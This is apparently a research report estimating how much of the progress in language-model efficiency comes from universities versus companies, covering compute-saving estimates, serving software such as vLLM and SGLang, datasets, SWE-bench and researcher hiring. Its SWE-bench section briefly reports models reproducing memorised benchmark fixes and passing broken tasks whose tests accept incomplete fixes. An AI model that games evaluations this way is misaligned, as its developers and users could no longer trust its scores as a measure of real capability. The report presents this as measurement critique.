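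The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the move from the older architecture, predicts a combined gain of 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Four of the changes made to Transformers after 2017 should together have given 3.55x, but gave only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a model's parts are suited to one another, so an older part may work worse in a modern model than in the model it came from. Removing one part from a modern model can therefore overstate how much that part contributed historically.

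A 7.9-fold gain is far short of 22,000-fold, so the team looked for the rest by comparing how Transformers and LSTMs improve with scale. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) are recurrent networks that were standard for language before the Transformer. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Excluding the part of the loss that no model can remove, loss fell with compute C as C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. It was 7.9-fold at the higher of two loss levels and 29-fold at the lower, and the team extrapolates it to about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

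By contrast, undoing the four later changes barely altered the slope. Those changes seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any size within the range of the experiments.

The other scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The error in the 2020 rule mattered more as training runs grew. Ho and colleagues had estimated that correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four for frontier models of the time.

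For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical scale they assume for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360:

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 scaling rule | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. Better data, other techniques or errors in either estimate could account for it.

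By the six-FLOP rule, the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the fitted lines to a run about 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller, and the fit still passes through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Better settings for LSTMs could also narrow the gap, because far fewer people have tuned them at scale. The ranking is more believable than the factor of 3,360, because the Transformer and Chinchilla dominate throughout the tested range.

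### What share could be academic?

Gundlach and colleagues do not divide the gain between universities and companies. The shares below are this report's own arithmetic from their figures.

If Google gets all the credit for the Transformer and DeepMind gets all the credit for Chinchilla, universities can get credit for at most the remaining factor of 2.6, which is 12% of the log gain (ln 2.6 / ln 3,360). Their true share would be lower, since companies also invented some of the remaining techniques. The 2.6 includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, which is an estimate from other papers. Without it, the remaining factor is only about 1.3, or 3% of the log gain.

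But Google's team built the Transformer partly from academic work, especially attention. Crediting half of the Transformer's 72% to earlier academic research raises the ceiling on universities' share to 48% (36% + 12%). Universities would then be credited with reducing compute by a factor of about 49 (√352 × 2.6), and companies by a factor of about 69.

The half is a guess, because nobody has measured how much of the Transformer's advantage came from parts that already existed. Adam is not a reason to raise it, since Gundlach and colleagues used AdamW to train their LSTMs too. The calculation also gives no credit for the academic work behind the LSTM, because it starts with the LSTM. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed it at a university and a public research institute in the 1990s.

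| Assumption | Highest possible academic share |
|---|---|
| Companies get all the credit for the Transformer and Chinchilla | 12% |
| The same, but universities also get the unexplained factor of 6.5 | 28% |
| Universities get half the credit for the Transformer | 48% |
| The calculation starts with an early Transformer instead of an LSTM, and companies get Chinchilla | 42% |

The last row uses the same 2.6 as the first. Its share is larger only because the total gain since the early Transformer is smaller, at 9.6. Gundlach and colleagues warn that measured rates of progress also depend on the baseline. In one of their examples, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

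For a forecast, the factor of 2.6 is more useful than any of the percentages, because developers can't switch from LSTMs to Transformers a second time. That factor works out to about 17% a year from 2017 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. At that rate, about eight months of compute growth would give developers the same 2.6-fold gain.

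The 2.6 could be too low, though. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers in which the gain from mixture-of-experts also grows with scale, reaching 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. With a gain of 7 instead of 2, the total would rise to about 11,800 and the first ceiling in the table would double to 24%. Most of the increase would depend on who gets credit for mixture-of-experts.

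### What the measure misses

FlashAttention is the clearest case where this measure fails. It runs much faster than standard attention but uses slightly more FLOP. It saves money by raising hardware utilisation, the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves.

Utilisation across the industry doesn't show FlashAttention's benefit either. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that engineers have to keep improving their software just to hold utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. A commenter on the post lists figures of 30% for an NVIDIA system in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and takes them as evidence that such work had saved little compute. But utilisation might have fallen steeply without that work, so the flat trend is very weak evidence of how much compute FlashAttention saved.

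The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used texts of only 128 tokens, so they could not have detected most of the benefits of long-text methods. Ring attention and linear attention with the delta rule are designed for texts thousands of times longer. RMSNorm's 9% saving also does not include its benefit to training stability, which matters a great deal in a run costing millions of dollars.

Byte-pair encoding is missing because loss per token depends on how the text is divided into tokens, which makes models with different tokenizers hard to compare. Gundlach and colleagues found an estimate of 1.68 for better tokenizers but left it out of their total as too uncertain. Byrnes thinks the comparison behind it is unrealistic because it includes a tokenizer built from English text and used on other languages.

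The table's largest omission is post-training. Epoch AI lists estimates of 5-fold to 30-fold gains for individual post-training methods and about 10-fold for early reasoning models on some benchmarks. A 10-fold gain would be slightly larger than the total 9.6-fold gain since the early Transformer, although benchmark scores and pretraining loss measure different things. If university methods such as DPO account for much of the post-training gain, the academic share could be considerably higher than in the table. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to estimate the trend.

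### Is most recent progress data progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters attribute too much progress to algorithms. He notes that Qwen3 and Llama 2 have almost the same architecture and training methods, but Qwen3 is far more capable. He attributes the difference to more data, and especially to data that more closely resembles the tasks used to test models. Early models learned mostly from uncurated web pages, while newer ones also learn from synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions. He adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from the large AI companies.

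Millidge made exceptions for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training), though both depend heavily on data. He also thought algorithms had begun to matter more by 2025, and gave Muon as one example. He proposed settling the question by training old and new recipes on old and new datasets.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) to UltraFineWeb, a filtered version of a much larger web crawl. They judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is not comparable across datasets. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0× and the newer recipe 3.7×, so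 data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a log scale.

These gains overlap too. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They conclude that data and model improvements are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The effects on scores may be independent, but that doesn't mean the compute savings multiply.

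Their models were larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues but still tiny by frontier standards. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so filtering may help it more than it helps a large one. Forethought cites a paper's claim that filtering becomes harmful with enough compute. The experiment also used short texts and left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts. Patel and Han add that model research was largely meant to make larger training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

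Another problem, which Ho raises in the Epoch AI newsletter, is that estimates of compute savings can leave out the compute used to train other models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30-fold only if the compute used to train the teacher is ignored. Synthetic data from a stronger model can inflate estimates in the same way, and a developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to copy.

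The emphasis on data conflicts less with Gundlach and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because the two rest on different measures. Gundlach and colleagues, like Ho's team, measured how well models predict a fixed kind of text, and better training data helps with that only a little. Patel and Han measured benchmark scores, which depend much more on whether the training data resembles the questions. People care more about what models can do than about how well they predict text, so the data argument is probably more relevant to forecasters. But some of the gains on benchmarks come from training aimed at the benchmarks.

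Progress in data could make universities look more or less important. DataComp-LM, a mixed project, claimed that its dataset made training about ten times as efficient. If that held for frontier models, one public dataset would match all the non-data gains that Gundlach and colleagues found after the early Transformer. However, in the same study, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Universities can study data filters cheaply, but they can't pay thousands of experts to write examples. As companies rely more on private data, a smaller share of progress in data may come from universities.

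### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies

Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, sorts progress into five kinds: improvements to the learning algorithm, methods that make long texts practical, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as RLHF that are hard to express as efficiency. He guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since the Transformer have saved less than a factor of ten in compute from 2018 to 2026, or about 30% a year.

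As a check, he takes nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of roughly 600. Byrnes suggests this split, to which the last column adds each part's share when hardware is left out:

| Source | Factor | Share of log gain without hardware |
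|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | — |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | 35% |
| Optimisations | 2.5 | 20% |
| Better data | 8 | 45% |

Byrnes's split is plausible and gives the right total, but he didn't measure the parts separately and says he didn't check the details. Other splits would give the same total. Still, his factor for data is not far from the 12.0 that Patel and Han later measured on different models.

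Byrnes also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress now brings a roughly fourfold gain each year. He argues that some of this may be double counting. If a company buys more chips, sees utilisation fall from 60% to 40%, and then restores it with better software, its engineers may record a 1.5-fold gain. Compared with the original run, though, the company has only bought more chips. Amodei knows far more than Byrnes about how Anthropic counts such gains, and he was describing the current rate, so it may be unfair of Byrnes to extend it over seven years.

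The commenter who listed the utilisation figures also objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of techniques. DeepSeek and Moonshot use many more, and Muon alone may reduce compute by a factor of two. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that their study covers innovations only up to 2023 and was not meant to include Muon or reinforcement learning. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and, in his revised post, raised his estimate of the gain since the Transformer and Chinchilla from 3–5× to 10×.

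Another commenter questioned the categories. Post-training lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it, so it could count as an efficiency gain. Synthetic data needs an algorithm to produce it, and data for reinforcement learning is useless until somebody invents the training method. This objection seems right, and it weakens any precise division between data and algorithms. For estimating the academic share, it is more useful to ask who developed each method or dataset than whether it counts as data or an algorithm.

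### Compute at the frontier and below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and explained each model's score y by its training compute C, its release period and its developer:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

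The period effect measures "shared progress", the average improvement across developers at a given amount of compute. It was 0.69 between the first and last periods. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, so a developer in the last period needed about 7.5 times less compute than one in the first period to get the same score.

At the frontier, this was small compared with the growth in compute. GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period, used an estimated 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, the best in the first. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, and the paper's summary figure of 80–90% comes from these shares. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, because many small models differ for other reasons.

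Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell by a factor of 50. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to this drop. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as small ones. Within the same company, after adjusting for compute and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

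The result for the frontier depends on an outsider's guess at GPT-4.5's training compute, since OpenAI hasn't published it. Mertens and colleagues report that compute still dominates when they drop such estimates. They also left out reasoning models, so the study provides little evidence about the models that have led since. Adding the ten excluded models made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

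The period effect includes anything that made later models better on average, so shared progress is not necessarily the contribution of public research. Companies may have discovered the same method separately, hired one another's staff, bought similar data or trained on answers from the same stronger model. Some may have prepared their models for this type of exam, which, like the other explanations, doesn't require a published paper.

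The period effect also leaves out some of the gains from public research. Developers already had AdamW and FlashAttention in the first period, so the gains from these methods are part of the baseline and aren't measured as progress. If a published method helps only the companies with engineers good enough to use it, part of its benefit is counted in the developer effect.

The factor of 7.5 is also unstable. The published coefficients imply a factor of about 2.2 for the 122 models from major developers, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no progress, and about 51 for the larger half of those models. In the full sample, all the shared progress came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. University research surely did not stop being useful in mid-2024, so the period effect is a poor measure of its value.

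The contribution of compute also depends on research. A company can use 5,000 times as much compute only if it can keep training stable and split the work efficiently over many more chips. The regression attributes the resulting improvement to compute, whether a company or a university developed the methods that made the larger run possible.

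## Tracing code, datasets and benchmarks

Universities also contribute software, training data and benchmarks, most of which a list of techniques misses. Public code repositories record who wrote each change and when, so a program's origin is usually easy to find. Its users are much harder to identify, because companies rarely publish the code they run on their own servers.

### The procedure for code

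1. Read the dependency list, which names the other programs that a piece of software needs. For example, the release notes for vLLM 0.27.0, a program for running language models, mention PyTorch 2.13.0 and Triton 3.7.1. For a closed product, look for open-source notices, the copyright statements that most licences require.
2. Find out who wrote the first version from the earliest changes and any accompanying paper, and classify those people by where they worked at the time.
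3. Find out who maintains the program now and who employs them.
4. Look for a statement by the model's developer that it uses the program, and record whether the use is in training, serving or small experiments.

Licence notices can miss many of the companies that use a piece of code. vLLM's licence, Apache 2.0, requires notices only from those who distribute the code. A company that runs a modified copy on its own servers and sells only the model's answers isn't distributing the code, so it doesn't have to mention vLLM.

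### vLLM and paged attention

vLLM began in 2023 at the Sky Computing Lab of the University of California, Berkeley. It addresses a shortage of memory. A GPU is most efficient when it works on many users' requests together, but each request needs its own KV cache, and the caches soon fill the GPU.

Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give the example of OPT-13B, a model from Meta with 40 layers. Each layer stores a key and a value of 5,120 numbers for every token, at two bytes per number:

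2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 = 819,200 bytes, or 800 KB per token

On a GPU with 40 GB of memory, the model's weights leave about 12 GB for the caches, enough for some 15,700 tokens. Earlier systems reserved an unbroken block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest text it might reach, which for this model is 2,048 tokens. Only seven requests would fit, and if each used 300 tokens, 85% of the reserved memory would stay empty. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in earlier systems held actual tokens.

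PagedAttention borrows paging from operating systems. It divides memory into small blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and gives a request another block only when its last one is full. A 300-token request then takes 19 blocks, and 51 such requests fit in memory instead of seven.

The blocks don't have to be next to each other, because a table records where each one is. Suppose blocks hold four tokens and a prompt has seven:

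| | First block, at position 7 | Second block, at position 1 | Third block, at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the prompt | 4 tokens | 3 tokens | Not yet reserved |
| After one new token | 4 tokens | 4 tokens | Not yet reserved |
| After two new tokens | 4 tokens | 4 tokens | 1 token |

The attention program looks up the positions and reads the blocks in order, so the output is the same as before. Several answers to one prompt can also share the prompt's blocks, and vLLM copies a block only when an answer has to change it. This suits GRPO, which samples a group of answers to every problem.

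vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems with the same delay for users. One of those systems, Orca, was not public, so the Berkeley team had to write its own version, which is a reason for some caution. But the team also wrote a version of Orca that knew in advance how long each answer would be, which no real system can know. On a set of real conversations, vLLM still handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests.

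The gain comes entirely from fitting more requests into memory. Attention itself became 20–26% slower than in NVIDIA's software, because the GPU has to look up the blocks. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an alternative to paging, reports measurements in which vLLM's attention program was up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2. It also reports that other serving software, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, uses paging. A search for vLLM's code would miss these copies of the idea.

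The vLLM paper has nine authors. Eight worked at universities and one was independent, so the paper counts as mixed under the rules used here, though few people would object to calling it academic.

### SGLang

Applications often start every request with the same long instructions, but when the paper *SGLang* came out in December 2023, most systems deleted the KV cache after each request and recomputed it for the next one. *SGLang* describes keeping the caches in a radix tree, where texts share a branch up to the point where they differ. When memory runs out, the system deletes the ends of the branches that have gone unused for longest.

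Suppose 100 requests share instructions of 1,000 tokens and each adds 100 tokens of its own. Processing the shared instructions once instead of 100 times reduces the prompt tokens the GPU processes from 110,000 to 11,000 (1,000 + 100 × 100). When an answer must follow a fixed format, SGLang also saves time by writing in one step any text that the format determines.

The paper reports up to 6.4 times the throughput of existing systems, including the version of vLLM available at the time. This is the best result from tests in which many requests shared text, so most users should expect a smaller gain.

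Accounts of SGLang's origin differ slightly. TechCrunch's *Sources*, a report on the company that grew out of the project, places it in the Berkeley laboratory of Ion Stoica, who is also an author of the vLLM paper. The SGLang paper lists Stanford first and Berkeley second. Ying Sheng, a key contributor to SGLang, is also listed on the vLLM paper, with both universities as affiliations. Which university gets the credit does not affect the academic share.

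### Which model developers use them

The evidence varies a lot between developers:

- **DeepSeek.** In *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*, DeepSeek (2025) confirmed that it had built its serving software on vLLM. DeepSeek added that its training framework relies on PyTorch, and that both had been "instrumental" in speeding up the training and deployment of its models.
- **xAI.** The developers of SGLang list xAI among their users, along with NVIDIA and the coding company Cursor. TechCrunch also names xAI and Cursor.
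- **Microsoft.** Lockwood (2026), in *SGLang*, a page of technical notes, records that Microsoft AI used it to fine-tune MAI-Thinking-1.
- **Zhipu AI.** SGLang's developers list slime, the reinforcement learning software behind the GLM models, among the programs that use SGLang.
- **Mistral AI, Meta and Google.** Futurum Group's *vLLM Becomes Production Infrastructure at PyTorch Conference 2026*, from a firm of analysts, names all three as contributors to vLLM. A company can contribute so that its customers can run vLLM on its chips or with its open-weight models, while serving its own best model with something else.

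Only DeepSeek's statement is first-hand and detailed. For closed developers, the best evidence concerns Ray, another Berkeley program, which spreads work over many machines. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2022 that the company used Ray to train its largest models.

A faster serving system mostly makes a finished model cheaper to run without making it more capable. But it can also reduce the hardware needed for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate huge numbers of answers during training. Generating answers took up 20 of the 28 nodes in Ai2's 32-billion-parameter run, so a system that does it twice as fast could cut the total to about 18.

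### Who owns the projects now

Both projects had become the basis of companies by 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) reports that a group including Stoica founded Inferact in January, at a valuation of $800 million. Berkeley's Chancellor's Fund was among the investors. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) reports that RadixArk, which sells tools based on SGLang, raised $100 million in May from Accel, NVIDIA, AMD and others. vLLM remains open source, and Berkeley has handed it to the PyTorch Foundation.

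The original vLLM had about 8,500 lines of Python and 2,000 lines of GPU and C++ code. By August 2026 it had 16,870 commits (recorded changes), and version 0.27.0 alone added 561 from 242 people. In the presentation *Project Update*, Smith, one of the main maintainers, counts more than 2,000 contributors from over 50 large companies. Smith works for the software company Red Hat, as do Goin, Shaw and colleagues, whose *How we optimized vLLM for DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how they sped up vLLM and added improvements that DeepSeek had released, so DeepSeek and vLLM each drew on the other's work.

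Company engineers have probably written most of today's vLLM, although nobody seems to have counted the lines by employer. Companies also pay for its upkeep now, so halving university budgets tomorrow would barely affect it. The cut would instead prevent new projects that the next group of doctoral students would have started.

### Triton

Companies adopted vLLM while its authors were still at Berkeley, whereas Triton's main author took the project with him when he moved to a company. Triton is a language and compiler for writing GPU programs. In CUDA, NVIDIA's language, a programmer directs individual threads and moves data in and out of on-chip memory by hand. In Triton, the programmer writes operations on whole blocks of numbers, in code that looks like Python, and the compiler divides the work among threads and handles most of the memory management.

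Philippe Tillet developed Triton as a doctoral student at Harvard and published it in 2019 with H. T. Kung and David Cox. Cox also worked at IBM, so the paper counts as mixed. Tillet then joined OpenAI, which released Triton 1.0 in 2021 and has continued to develop it. PyTorch's compiler now produces Triton code for GPUs, and vLLM also depends on Triton. Triton has also helped academics. Songlin Yang and colleagues used it to write fast programs for delta-rule attention, a form of attention that companies then used in their models.

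A researcher who looks only at the repository might take Triton for an OpenAI product. A study of Tillet's career alone would record a hire and might miss the software. Counting both the software and the hire would count a single contribution twice. It is also hard to say how successful Triton would have been if Tillet had stayed at Harvard, because OpenAI paid for the years of engineering that made it reliable.

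### What universities take from companies

vLLM shows how much an academic project can depend on industry. Kwon and colleagues wrote vLLM with PyTorch, which came from Meta, and adapted an attention program from NVIDIA. They tested it on Meta's OPT and LLaMA models, using GPUs rented from Google. In their paper, they thank Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and several other companies for gifts. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave vLLM a grant two months after its release.

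Academic research commonly relies on companies' software and models. Eastwood notes in *Study*, an article from MIT's business school, that PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow are both widely used in universities. Most of the academic post-training research described earlier also started from a company's open-weight model. Without the companies' contributions, academics would still have had some software, because PyTorch descends from Torch, which began in 2002 at Idiap, a Swiss research institute. But they could not have replaced the pretrained models, which cost far more to train than a university can spend.

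The academic contribution depends partly on what companies choose to release. If companies stopped publishing model weights, academics would probably produce less work that matters to frontier models, even with the same number of researchers and the same budgets.

### Mistakes in tracing code

Popularity on GitHub is a poor measure of use in frontier models. vLLM has more than 70,000 stars, but a star is just a bookmark that anyone with an account can add. Smith's figure of over 500,000 GPUs running vLLM around the clock is better evidence that people rely on it, but it doesn't show which models they run. Support for a model also doesn't show that the model's developer uses vLLM. Version 0.27.0 can run Kimi K3, so anyone with enough GPUs can serve that model with vLLM, but Moonshot may use something else.

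Private forks cause the opposite error, because outsiders cannot see when a company has copied a project's code and developed it separately. DeepSeek's serving software started as an early copy of vLLM, which its engineers changed so heavily that they decided it was impractical to release. DeepSeek volunteered this, and nobody could have established it from public code. Other companies may well have similar copies, so a list of confirmed users is a minimum.

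A private fork also makes it hard to decide how much credit the university deserves. DeepSeek's engineers had been rewriting their copy for over a year. The original code may only have saved them a few months at the start, or its basic design may still account for most of the speed. To find out, DeepSeek would have to compare its current system with one that had no paging, and it has published no such test.

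### Public datasets

Datasets are harder to trace than code because developers seldom list them. GPT-4 is one of the few clear cases among closed frontier models. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report that it had included training problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems from Berkeley and the University of Chicago, and from its own GSM8K. These problems were a tiny fraction of the training data. More recently, the GLM-5 team used a text classifier from DataComp-LM. This is evidence that the classifier was useful, but not that the team trained on DataComp-LM's dataset.

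Researchers can also ask a model to recite a text it should not know, a test that has become important for benchmarks. If the model succeeds, the text was in its training data, but the test does not show which copy the developer used.

### How SWE-bench became a target

A benchmark can influence development even if it introduces no new technique. Researchers choosing between two training recipes compare their benchmark scores, and the recipe that scores higher goes into the next model. Developers can also model reinforcement learning problems on a benchmark that checks answers automatically. Companies like to advertise high scores, which gives their staff a reason to work on whatever the well-known benchmarks measure.

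SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), all at Princeton or the University of Chicago, built it by filtering about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept changes that resolved a reported issue and came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue and the code, and succeeds if its own change passes the tests.

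When SWE-bench was released, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of its tasks. Most problems in OpenAI's HumanEval, an earlier coding test, take a few lines of code to solve, so SWE-bench gave developers a much harder goal. The SWE-bench team also released about 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects and used them to fine-tune two versions of Meta's CodeLlama.

Other researchers soon designed methods for the test. *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) lists SWE-agent, which gives a model a set of commands for working on a computer, and MAGIS, which divides the job among several agents with different roles. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) recounts that OpenAI worked with the Princeton team on an improved version in August 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers checking each one,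 and kept 500. Scores on the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, calls it one of the benchmarks that "the labs love to list".

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tasks. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%). Many had tests that required a detail, such as a function name, that the issue never mentioned. A model that solved every task except these would score 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

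The second reason is that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each could reproduce parts of some original fixes or issues, sometimes word for word. The fixes are in public repositories, so the models could have learned them there without being trained on SWE-bench itself.

OpenAI had some incentive to find fault with SWE-bench Verified, because a rival, Anthropic, held the top score. But OpenAI published its examples, and its own models were among those that had memorised answers. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, now also rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

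OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because some of their tests accept incomplete fixes.

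### Does a benchmark speed up progress?

The rise from 2% to 81% doesn't settle whether SWE-bench helped models improve, because they would have become better at fixing software after 2023 without it. The two scores also come from different sets of tasks, and the later models could run code and correct their mistakes, while Claude 2 had to write its change in one attempt.

Some comparisons would be more informative:

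- **Fresh tasks.** Researchers could collect new issues, written after a model's training data ends, and compare scores. If the model does much worse on them, part of its benchmark score came from memorised answers or habits that suit the test. Jimenez and colleagues did a simple version in 2023, and most models scored about the same on issues from before and after the start of that year. OpenAI's findings suggest that this would no longer hold.
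- **Other languages.** SWE-bench uses only Python. If it steered development, models should have improved faster at fixing Python than at fixing Java after 2023, allowing for the amount of code available in each. General progress in coding should have helped both.
- **Company records.** The most direct evidence would be how much training compute a company moved to software issues after SWE-bench appeared, and whether it copied the format for its own training problems. No frontier developer has published this.

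A good result on new tasks would show that the skill is real, but not that the benchmark caused it. The comparison between programming languages comes closer to testing whether the benchmark was the cause, though companies had commercial reasons to favour Python regardless of the benchmark.

SWE-bench probably sped up work on coding agents somewhat. It came with a method for turning public code into thousands of problems whose solutions a program can check, which is what reinforcement learning needs. But companies were already selling coding assistants and wanted them to do more, so they would have needed a similar test before long. A faulty benchmark can also slow progress if developers choose a training method that fits its quirks over one that would have made a better model.

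## Tracing people

Universities also train many of the people who build frontier models. Triton's creator took his software with him when he joined OpenAI, but most recruits bring nothing so easy to trace. Their time at university can still help the company in three ways. It can make them better researchers (training), make it easier to spot people who would have been just as good anyway (selection), or give them a specific method to bring to the company (transfer).

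A forecast depends on which of these effects matters most. Suppose university funding halved. If training matters most, companies would run short of good researchers a few years later, when the doctoral students whom universities could no longer fund would have graduated. If selection matters most, companies would lose a convenient way of finding talent, but they could set their own tests. If transfer matters most, they would lose any methods that nobody else soon discovered.

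### The procedure for people

1. Take the author list of a model's report. Start with the core contributors if the report marks them, because some lists run to hundreds of names.
2. Find each person's doctorate and earlier papers, and check that they belong to the same person.
3. Record where and when the person did each piece of work. Footnotes and acknowledgements often reveal more than the affiliations under the title.
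4. Look in the model's report for a method that the person worked on at university. A citation to the person's own paper makes the link fairly strong.
5. Ask whether the developer could have got the method from the paper or the code without hiring anyone.

A match at step 4 is evidence of transfer. Without a match, training and selection both remain possible, and an author list isn't enough to tell them apart.

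### AlexNet and DNNresearch

In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet and entered it in an international image-recognition contest. The right label was not among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The three then set up a company, DNNresearch, which Google bought in March 2013. *연봉 격차 넘어 GPU·데이터까지… 최전선 AI 연구도 기업 중심으로*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes the company as less than a year old, with three people and no product. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid up to $44 million, or nearly $15 million a person. Hinton and his students stopped the auction because they wanted to work at Google, and nobody disclosed the final price. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton worked there and kept a post at Toronto.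 Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, treat the sale as an early sign that AI research was moving from universities to companies.

There are few steps between the university and the company, and the dates fit. But the AlexNet paper came out in 2012, so all four bidders could read about the method for free. They evidently valued its authors far more than the paper. The authors knew how to make such networks work, which few people did at the time, and they might invent something else.

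Each bidder also had a reason to keep the researchers away from the other three. The part of the price that reflects this rivalry is a poor measure of progress across the industry, because another bidder would have hired the same people if Google had not.

### The diffusion transformer and Sora

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, the developer mixes an image z with random noise ε and trains a network to predict the noise from the mixture:

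z_t = √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

If ᾱ is 0.64, a value of 5 with noise of 1 becomes 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. If the model predicts the noise correctly, it can recover the original as (4.6 − 0.6)/0.8 = 5. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step.

The leading diffusion models of 2022 used a U-Net, a type of network designed for images. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a Transformer. They compressed each image into a grid of 32 × 32 positions and cut the grid into patches, which the Transformer treats as tokens. Patches of 2 × 2 give 256 tokens. Their models took between 0.3 and 118.6 billion FLOP to process an image once. The models that used more compute generated better images, and the best one beat all earlier diffusion models on a standard test.

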